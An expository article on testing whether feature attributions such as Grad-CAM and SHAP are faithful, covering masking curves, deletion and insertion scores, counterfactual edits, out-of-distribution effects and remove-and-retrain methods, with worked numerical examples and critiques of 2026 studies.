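# Testing whether feature attributions are faithful: masking, counterfactual inputs and distance shifts in embedding space

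## What an attribution claims and what would make it faithful

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a score for how much that part contributed to the output. In a photograph, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the image. In a row of a table, the parts are the columns. Two widely used methods are Grad-CAM, made for image networks, and SHAP, which works with almost any model.

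People act on these scores. A radiologist may trust a flagged finding because the heat map highlights the lung, and a lender in the United States has to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. But nobody can look up which features a large network relied on. To test the scores, researchers change the high-scoring and low-scoring features separately and compare how much the model's output changes in each case.

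A trained model is a function $f$ with fixed weights. A classifier computes one number per class, the class score, and a final step (the softmax) converts these scores into probabilities. A feature is any piece of the input that the attribution method scores separately. An attribution belongs to one feature, one input and one output, and it can change when any of these does. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and a cat. With the same network and picture, the map for the class "boxer" covers the dog and the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat.

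### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter responds at each location. The method usually uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like object parts and the maps still keep the layout of the image. $A^k$ denotes the $k$-th feature map, and $y^c$ denotes the score of class $c$ before the softmax. The computation has four steps.

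1. Compute the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every map, meaning the rate at which the class score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map, which gives the map a single weight:
$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
3. Add up the maps with these weights and set every negative result to zero (an operation known as ReLU):
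$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and lay it over the picture.

The heat map is coarse because it has only as many cells as the network's last feature maps. In VGG, a standard image network of the time, these measure 14 by 14, so the heat map contains 196 numbers. Step 4 makes it look smooth but adds no information. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a case where this coarseness is a problem. Each cell of a 14-by-14 map stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map shows where the hand is but not the boundaries between the fingers. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed something similar with the cat. Their map showed where the animal was, but not why the network had answered "tiger cat" rather than some other kind of cat.

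The ReLU in step 3 removes negative values, so the map shows only positive evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the regions that raise the class score, reasoned that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture, and found that localization got worse without the ReLU. However, the ReLU also makes a zero on the map ambiguous, because the region may have made no difference or may have counted against the class. If the dog in the photograph lowers the score for "tiger cat", removing the dog will change that score even though the dog's region has an attribution of zero.

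### SHAP

SHAP keeps the negative contributions. It takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the prediction as the payout. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is

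$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that the number of model evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added feature. Thirty features already require about a billion, so most software for general models estimates $\phi_i$ by sampling.

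What is the model's output when a feature is not known? Most models cannot accept a blank, so something has to stand in for the absent value. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists the common conventions. One assigns each feature a fixed baseline value. Another draws the missing values from a background dataset, runs the model on each completed row and averages the predictions. Either way, $v(\varnothing)$ is the prediction with every feature absent, and the attributions sum to the gap between the actual prediction and that baseline:

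$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

Attributions can depend heavily on the stand-in values, as a small invented credit model shows. The model's score is $2md-0.5j$, and a higher score favours refusal. Here $m$ is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment, $d$ is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and $j$ is 1 if the applicant has held a job for a long time. The product $md$ comes from an example in Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. An applicant with all three properties scores 1.5. The table compares that applicant with two baselines that both score 0.

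| Feature | Attribution against a baseline with none of the three | Attribution against a baseline with a missed payment only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment | +1.0 | 0 |
| High debt | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Long employment | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Both columns are correct answers to different questions about the same prediction, but a lender using the second would never mention the missed payment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. More computation does not solve this problem. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), different background distributions define different target values, so two SHAP runs with different backgrounds can disagree even if both are exact.

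Sometimes the purpose of an explanation suggests a baseline. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing loan refusal notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and reports the groups of features that account for most of the difference. An approved applicant is a sensible baseline for explaining a refusal, though other baselines could be chosen.

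Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ by averaging the model's output over the absent features given the known ones, but common estimators simplify this by treating features as independent. When features are correlated, these estimators can combine values that never occur together in real data, and so evaluate the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it was trained on.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

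Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did on a given input, while plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and assumes it describes how the model actually reached that prediction.

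Showing that an explanation helps its users does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

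Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct attribution is known in advance. They trained a VGG-like classifier with a block of weights fixed at zero, so that nothing in the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image could affect the output. The right class was still among its top five predictions for 87.0 percent of validation images, against 90.4 percent for a version without this constraint. They then prepared two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture shows two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower animal mostly in the unused strip.

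Grad-CAM put positive attributions in that strip. A heat map that marks both animals looks reasonable to a viewer, but it is wrong for this network. On average, the strip held about 22 percent of the map's norm (the square root of its summed squared values). A completely even map would have had about 49 percent there, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the image that mattered. It still marks the strip because step 2 of the computation gives each feature map one averaged weight and applies it to the whole map, including cells that the later layers ignore.

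Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that one method credited pixels in the strip, which could not affect the output. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, put nothing in the strip but left out pixels that could matter. Its maps were blank over 61 percent of the image, although only 24 percent was out of reach, because the surviving cells also draw on pixels beyond the patches they nominally cover.

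An attribution can look wrong to a person and still be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent. This is decent evidence that the maps had highlighted features the network used.

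Cases from medical imaging are less artificial. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared attribution methods on a breast MRI classifier. Most of the class-specific methods located the lesion in malignant cases, but their results differed substantially when the researchers masked the highlighted regions and measured the model's confidence.

Whether the model's answer is correct is also a separate matter. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished correct findings from false alarms. For a convolutional network at its training hospital, the Grad-CAM measure scored 0.484, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the map-based measure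 rose to 0.618 but was still worse than confidence. These scores relate plausibility to correctness and don't measure faithfulness, since a faithful map of a mistaken decision may well concentrate on the lungs.

For these reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. If people already understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

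### Embeddings and two kinds of counterfactual

A test of faithfulness needs some measure of how far the model moved. The class score is the obvious one, but some models have no classes. A face-verification system, for example, compares two photographs by their embeddings. An embedding is the vector by which a model represents an input at some layer. For embeddings $z$ and $z'$, the two usual distances are

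$$d_{\text{Euclidean}}=\sqrt{\sum_i(z_i-z'_i)^2},\qquad d_{\text{cosine}}=1-\frac{z\cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between their vectors, so doubling every coordinate of an embedding gives a point at zero cosine distance from the original but a positive Euclidean distance. A distance shift is the change in an embedding's position caused by an edit to the input.

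The edits are often called "counterfactual", a term that covers two different procedures. In counterfactual masking, the tester picks features (usually by their attributions), replaces them with plausible alternatives, and keeps the rest of the input. The model's answer may or may not change. To find a label-changing counterfactual, the tester searches for an edited input, close to the original, that does change the answer. Suppose the invented lender refuses anyone who scores above zero. Clearing the missed payment lowers the applicant's score to −0.5 and gets the loan approved. Clearing the debt also gets it approved, so one refusal can have several label-changing counterfactuals.

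The edits in the second procedure need not be realistic. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), on medical images, observes that many techniques change the prediction by filling parts of the image with irregular and meaningless values. Selvaraju and colleagues use "counterfactual" in another way. Their "counterfactual explanations" are Grad-CAM maps computed by reversing the sign of the gradient, without editing the image. These maps highlight regions whose removal should make the model more confident.

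### The prediction under test

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input are more relevant than others, which can be tested by erasure. The test assumes that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not fully endorse. The credit applicant's features do not contribute independently. Against the first baseline, the missed payment and the high debt each have an attribution of 1, but clearing the missed payment alone lowers the score by 2, and clearing the debt afterwards changes nothing. The attributions are exact Shapley values, yet they do not predict the effect of changing one feature.

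The ranking is more accurate, since clearing either of those features changes the score by more than the 0.5 from removing the long employment. Shanklin and colleagues note that one can read a list of attributions as a forecast of score changes, as a ranking, or merely as a set of important features, and these readings lead to competing formal definitions of faithfulness. The masking tests rely mainly on the ranking.

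Long employment has the lowest attribution in the row, at −0.5, but removing it still changes the score, by raising it. A tester who wants to know how far the model's output moves, in either direction, should therefore rank SHAP values by absolute value. This applies particularly to embeddings, because a distance has no sign.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early version of the comparison on 2,510 images. They masked patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM had given high values to the patches that changed it most. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of the three earlier methods they tried.

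Stated generally, let $x_H$ be the input after a change to its $k$ highest-ranked features, and $x_L$ the input after the same kind of change to its $k$ lowest-ranked features. If the attribution is faithful, changing the high-ranked features should move the model more:

$$D(x,x_H)>D(x,x_L)$$

where $D$ is either the absolute change in the class score or the distance between the two embeddings.

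## Masking features in order of attribution

The prediction $D(x,x_H)>D(x,x_L)$ depends on $k$, the number of features the tester changes. An attribution may correctly identify the five most important features but rank the next fifty poorly. Most masking tests therefore vary $k$, masking a growing share of the input and recording the model's output at every stage.

1. Run the model on the intact input and note the class it predicts. Follow the score or probability of this class throughout, even if the model later prefers another.
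2. Compute the attribution for that class and rank the features by it. The ranking stays fixed from here on.
3. Choose a masking operator, the rule for what replaces a masked feature. It may be zero, a constant grey or a blurred copy of the image.
4. Mask the highest-ranked feature and rerun the model. Then mask the next one as well, and continue until nothing of the input remains. This is high-first masking.
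5. Return to the intact input and do the same from the bottom of the ranking. This is low-first masking.
6. Plot both series of outputs against the share of the input masked, reduce them to a score, and average the score over many inputs.

Many papers call the two orders MoRF ("most relevant first") and LeRF ("least relevant first"). Both curves start at the intact input and end at the fully masked one. If the attribution is faithful, the MoRF curve drops early and the LeRF curve stays high until near the end.

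### An example with four features

Take a model with four features and the score

$$0.1+0.4a+0.3b+0.1c+0.05d$$

All four features are 1, and masking a feature sets it to 0. The features don't interact, so the exact attributions against a baseline of zeros are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Features masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-first score | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
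| Low-first score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

The mean gap over the four masking steps is $(0.35+0.55+0.35+0)/4=0.3125$, and every other ranking of these features gives a lower mean. Swapping $c$ and $d$ lowers it only to 0.2875, because the two features have similarly small effects. Swapping $a$ and $d$ lowers it to −0.2125. The sizes of the attributions don't affect the result, so a method that gave $a$ a value of 0.9 and the others almost nothing would also get 0.3125 if it kept them in the right order.

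Random rankings have a mean gap of zero. Reversing a ranking swaps the high-first and low-first curves, so the gap keeps its size but changes sign. The 24 possible rankings form 12 such pairs, and the gaps in each pair cancel. This holds for any model, even if the features' effects don't add up, provided that both directions use the same masking operator.

A single random ranking can still score well by luck. Across the 24 rankings here, the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.18, more than half the score of the perfect ranking. A random baseline should therefore average over many random rankings or many inputs.

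In this additive model, one curve determines the other because each matching pair of scores, such as the high-first score after one step and the low-first score after three, adds up to 1.05. Real networks combine features in ways that break this relation, which is a reason to draw both curves.

### The scores, and whether high or low is good

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined two scores that do not rely on human outlines of objects, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. Deletion is the area under the high-first curve, and a low value is good. Insertion is the area under the curve produced by starting from a fully masked image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, and a high value is good.

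If the masking operator is the same, the insertion curve is the low-first masking curve read backwards and has the same area, because restoring the top $k$ features leaves only the lowest-ranked ones masked. In the four-feature example, the area is 0.369 under the deletion curve and 0.681 under the insertion curve, and the difference is the 0.3125 found above.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different operators for deletion and insertion. They filled deleted regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because sharp-edged shapes on a blank canvas can mislead the classifier. With two operators, the expected difference between insertion and deletion is no longer zero for a random ranking. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) avoids this by masking with zeros in both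 directions. It reports the area under the curve when low-attribution features are masked first, minus the area when high-attribution features are masked first.

Researchers working on text often test a selected passage instead of a full ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that supply supporting snippets, proposed a pair of scores for this. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class, $r$ the selected passage and $x\setminus r$ the text without it:

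$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the passage ought to weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because the passage alone ought to support nearly the same prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a more sufficient passage has a lower score.

To measure the average confidence drop, the tester also keeps the important parts of the image and dims the rest, by rescaling the attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying the image by it. If the class probability goes from $y$ to $o$, the drop is $\max(0,y-o)/y$, averaged over images and written as a percentage. A lower percentage is better, but a map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score 0 percent, so the metric favours broad maps.

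Another common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the output during high-first masking. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, used it to test Grad-CAM on detectors of faked video. They trained one detector on pooled data and others by federated learning, in which organisations share weight updates but not their data. They simulated five organisations. When the organisations' data were similar or moderately different, Grad-CAM was at least as faithful on the federated detectors as on the pooled one. When the data differed most, its maps became incoherent and, on average, misleading. An attribution method that scores well on one trained model may therefore score worse after the model is retrained.

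| Score | What it measures | Good value | Four-feature example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Area under the high-first curve | Low | 0.369 |
| Insertion | Area under the curve as the top features return | High | 0.681 |
| Area between the curves | Low-first area minus high-first area | High | 0.3125 |
| AOPC | Average fall during high-first masking | High | 0.6875 |
| Comprehensiveness | Fall after removing the top features | High | 0.70 (top two) |
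| Sufficiency | Fall when only the top features remain | Low | 0.15 (top two) |
| Average confidence drop | Percentage fall after multiplying the input by the map | Low | 23% |

The name of a score does not always make clear whether high or low is better. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) reports a "Region Deletion AUC" for which high is better, because it sums the drops in probability instead of the probabilities that remain.

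Deletion and insertion also reward somewhat different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. It also finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more of the secondary evidence. According to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), the first few steps largely determine both scores. Its results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs show that a raw score means little without a random baseline. Random rankings earned insertion scores between 0.115 and 0.233, depending on the network. On the network where they earned 0.233, the attribution method Occlusion scored lower, at 0.154.

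### Coarse maps and signed values

Grad-CAM maps should be tested by masking regions, because they are so coarse that interpolation alone determines the order of pixels within each cell. Caicedo and colleagues found that every map-based method they tried scored near zero on a pixel-level measure. They switched to square patches between 8 and 32 pixels wide, depending on the image size, and masked them in ten steps. Grad-CAM then averaged 0.614, the best of four methods, but the lowest average was close, at 0.582.

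Grad-CAM replaces negative values in its map with zeros, so a large part of the map may be tied for the lowest score. Masking the lowest-scoring regions first then starts with these tied regions, in an arbitrary order.

SHAP keeps the sign, so the tester has to choose between ranking by signed value and ranking by absolute value. Suppose the four-feature score is instead

$$0.2+0.4a+0.3b+0.1c-0.2d$$

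so that $d$ now counts against the class. Signed values give the order $a,b,c,d$. Low-first masking removes $d$ first, the score rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the mean gap is 0.5. Absolute values give the order $a,b,d,c$, and the mean gap falls to 0.35 even though the attributions are exact in both cases. A test that follows the class score up and down should use signed values.

Ranking features by absolute attribution suits a test of how far the output moves in either direction, but opposite effects cancel when masking is cumulative. In this example, masking $a$ and $b$ lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, and then masking $d$ raises it to 0.3. Masking $d$ affects the output, but it reduces the total change from 0.7 to 0.5.

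Su and Luo offer some evidence for keeping the signs of attributions. Their method, BiCAM, produces signed maps for vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. They compared it with three other methods by masking all 196 patches one at a time. On ImageNet, the area between the curves was 0.382 for BiCAM and 0.369 for the second-best method, AGCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. BiCAM's whole advantage came from the low-first curve, where negative values would be expected to help, and it did slightly worse than AGCAM on the high-first curve. On two collections of photographs with several objects, however, most of its lead came from the high-first curve. BiCAM also combines the network's layers differently, so the signs may not explain the whole improvement.

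In another case from the same experiments, a smoother setting of BiCAM made its maps more faithful but less plausible. The area between the curves rose from 0.463 to 0.490, but the maps overlapped much less with the objects that people had marked.

The test result also depends on the baseline used to compute the attributions. In tests on tabular data, Caicedo and colleagues set each feature to a baseline value and checked whether the resulting changes in the model's output matched the attributions. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, had the highest correlation or tied for it on all nine datasets. On a set of German credit records, its correlation was 0.962, against 0.756 for a version of SHAP. But Integrated Gradients used the training mean as its baseline, while SHAP averaged over 50 background rows. A test that replaces features with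 one fixed value is closer to what Integrated Gradients measures than to what SHAP measures.

### Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on hands and leaves

Two studies from 2026 ran almost the same test on similar networks, each with just under 300,000 parameters, and got opposite results for deletion. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* covers photographs of hand signs, and *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) classifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Both studies compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, which uses a weighted average of the gradients instead of a plain one and produced more compact maps in these studies. Each study tested the maps on 200 images.

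| Images and ranking | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Average confidence drop (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Hand signs, random baseline | 0.211 | 0.605 | not reported |
| Plants, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.5% |
| Plants, Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.6% |
| Plants, random baseline | 0.225 | 0.902 | not reported |

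On the hand signs, both methods clearly beat the random baseline, and Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on every score. The researchers' explanation is that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, while the Grad-CAM++ maps cover little more than the fingers. That is plausible, but a compact map would score poorly on average confidence drop in any case, because multiplying the image by the map blacks out most of the image. The deletion and insertion results are better evidence, since those tests eventually mask the same number of pixels for every ranking.

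On the plant images, deleting the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest hurt the prediction less than random deletion did. Mandal and colleagues point out that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over. Removing one compact region therefore leaves plenty of diseased tissue for the network to use.

The size and arrangement of the masked regions probably matter as well. In the sign-language study, the random baseline ranked individual pixels, so it scattered small holes across the image. If the plant study did the same, its random baseline resembled visual noise. In a separate test, strong noise cut the accuracy of the plant study's network from 99.6 to 20.2 percent. A fairer random baseline for a coarse map would shuffle patches as large as the map's cells, so that both rankings remove the same kind of region.

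The insertion result is also weaker than it looks. Grad-CAM's 0.932 is only 0.03 above the random baseline, which was computed on 50 images instead of 200. The network kept over 90 percent accuracy at four of the five blur strengths tested, so the blurred starting image may already have contained most of what the network needed, leaving little room for any ranking to score much better than another.

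Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion and the average confidence drop are the more informative scores for such images, and that both favour the maps over the random baseline. But they report no random value for the average confidence drop, so only insertion supports the claim about the baseline. They also explain deletion's failure after seeing the result. Insertion's success would be stronger evidence if they had chosen that score beforehand because leaves fill the frame.

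If deletion and insertion use the same masking operator, random orderings should give both the same area on average. The random baselines are 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion in the hand-sign study, and 0.225 and 0.902 in the plant study. Both papers mention only a blurred baseline, but differences this large suggest that deletion and insertion used different fills, as in the original work by Petsiuk and colleagues. In that case, subtracting one score from the other would not give the area between the high-first and low-first curves.

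### SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME on clothing

Ahmad, Lashari and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification*, tested the attribution methods SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME on small grey images of clothes. LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. Their network classifies 91.5 percent of the test images correctly. For each of 200 random test images, they set the 78 highest-ranked of the 784 pixels to zero and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, with a larger fall counting as better.

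| Method | Mean fall in probability | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.352 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.327 | 0.399 |
| LIME | 0.301 | 0.421 |

Ahmad and colleagues used high-first masking, stopped at a single point, and ran neither a low-first comparison nor a random baseline. They reason that masking 10 percent of the pixels at random should lower the probability by about 10 percent, and that all three methods lowered it far more. But the drop from random masking need not be proportional. Many pixels in these images are already black, so setting them to zero changes nothing, while scattered black dots on a shirt could lower the probability by more than their share of the pixels. Only a run with random pixels would show which effect is larger.

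The researchers also ranked pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, but measured the signed fall in the predicted class's probability. Some of the masked pixels may have counted against that class, and masking those would raise its probability and shrink the average fall. This could affect the three methods to different degrees.

The order of the methods is the weakest result. Each standard deviation is larger than the mean beside it, so the effect of masking varied enormously from image to image. To see whether a lead could be luck, one needs the standard error of the difference between two means. For $n$ images, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the two methods' results across images, it is

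$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}{n}}$$

If the methods' results were uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), the standard error of the difference between any two methods would be about 0.04. SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients (0.025) would then be less than one standard error, and its lead over LIME (0.051) would be about 1.25 standard errors. Both would fall short of the nearly two standard errors usually required to treat a difference as more than chance.

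The three methods' results are probably correlated, because all three were tested on the same images. An image that the network barely recognises may lose its label whichever pixels are masked. SHAP's lead over LIME would pass the usual significance threshold if the correlation $\rho$ between their results were above roughly 0.59, and its lead over Integrated Gradients would pass if the corresponding $\rho$ were above roughly 0.90. The published means and standard deviations don't give $\rho$, so they aren't enough to rank the three methods.

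A paired test compares the two methods on the same images. For each of the 200 images, the tester subtracts one method's result from the other's. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester can therefore flip the signs of the differences at random many thousands of times and count how often their average is at least as large as the real one.

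Caicedo and colleagues did this for Grad-CAM and their own map method on the same images. On one set of 200 images, their method led by 0.013, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.026, but the lead was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Over 4,784 pairs from all their datasets and networks, Grad-CAM led by 0.011, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.012. That lead is less than half of SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients on the clothing images, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. They still consider the difference minor in practice.

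## What goes wrong when masked features are blanked out

Masking features with a constant such as zero or grey is meant only to remove information, but the constant can itself add evidence for a class. Masking also produces out-of-distribution inputs, so a drop in score may occur because the masked picture is unusual, not because the masked features are missing.

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of added evidence. A classifier separates black cats from white cats, and an attribution correctly highlights a black cat's fur. Zero usually means black, so setting those pixels to zero leaves the fur black. The "black cat" score may stay the same or rise, which gives the correct attribution a poor deletion score. Filling the pixels with white has the opposite problem, because it adds evidence for "white cat".

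Zhu and colleagues measured how strange masked images are by using a detector to distinguish them from ordinary ones. They report the probability that it scores a random masked image as stranger than a random ordinary image, so 0.5 is chance. For the images used in insertion and deletion tests, this probability was 0.897 with a convolutional network and 0.878 with a vision transformer. Images with generated content in the gaps were harder to detect, at 0.686 and 0.645.

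Some fill values lie outside the range of any real image. In their breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues rescaled the scans and used −10 for "black" and +10 for "white", both beyond any intensity in the test set. They compared these with two milder options: filling with the lowest intensity in each scan, and attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's computation.

### Replacing words in a text

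*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem because a model's response to them depends on things other than what it learned from data. The usual complaint is that nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strange input caused the output to change. The paper considers this complaint not well argued, because for one particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change.

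One example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a placeholder token that never occurred in this training. The model's output for the placeholder depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. Any score that compares the real word with the placeholder therefore partly measures arbitrary effects of training.

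Hase and colleagues then measured how accurate ordinary models were with five kinds of replacement. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using the same selection for every kind of replacement, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement itself.

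| Replacement | What happens to a removed token | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention mask | The model's attention computation skips it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its position | One of the two best |
| Slice out | It disappears and the text closes up | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its input vector | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
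| Marginalize | A language model proposes words, and the tester combines the predictions for them | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The last result is surprising, since the proposed words should look natural. This may be because they add meaning of their own. If "dreadful" is masked in a review, for example, a language model may well fill the gap with "wonderful". Accuracy can't distinguish this effect from the effect of unnatural input, so it is an imperfect measure of how far an input is out of distribution.

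### Masking and retraining

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy. If masked images are unfamiliar to the model, train a new model on masked images. They called the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
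3. Choose a share of pixels to remove, such as 30 percent, and replace that share of the highest-ranked pixels in every image with a constant.
4. Train a new classifier on the masked training images, with their original labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other shares.

In ROAR, lower accuracy is better because it means the attribution identified the pixels that carried the information. Sarpong and Commey rate ROAR as one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the distribution shift. But it takes a lot of compute, since every point on the curve requires a full retraining.

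The first results were bleak for attribution methods. Several popular ones did no better than a random ranking, as Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) recount in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They pointed out that ROAR looks at only one end of the ranking, and proposed DiffROAR to compare both ends. The tester keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in every image and trains one network, then keeps only the bottom $k$ percent and trains another:

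$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{top }k}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }k}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means the high-ranked pixels are more useful for the task than the low-ranked ones.

Shah and colleagues applied this to input gradients, which rank each pixel by how strongly a slight change in it would affect the class score. For ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, the score was negative on two collections of photographs whenever they kept fewer than 40 percent of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their input had mostly positive scores.

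A negative score could be an artefact of retraining, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset where they knew the relevant feature. Each image stacks two blocks in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a meaningless pattern. Blanking the pattern changed almost none of the networks' predictions, yet the input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This shows, without relying on retraining, that input gradients can be unfaithful, but it doesn't prove that DiffROAR is accurate on photographs.

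### The retrained model is a different model

An attribution describes one network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of another, trained on the masked images. Suppose every horse photograph carries the photographer's watermark, and a network recognises horses by the watermark alone. A faithful attribution highlights the watermark. When ROAR removes it, the new network learns what horses look like instead, and accuracy hardly falls. The faithful attribution therefore gets a poor score because the data contained a second clue that the original network never used. DiffROAR would give a score near zero, since either the watermark or the horse is enough to train a good network.

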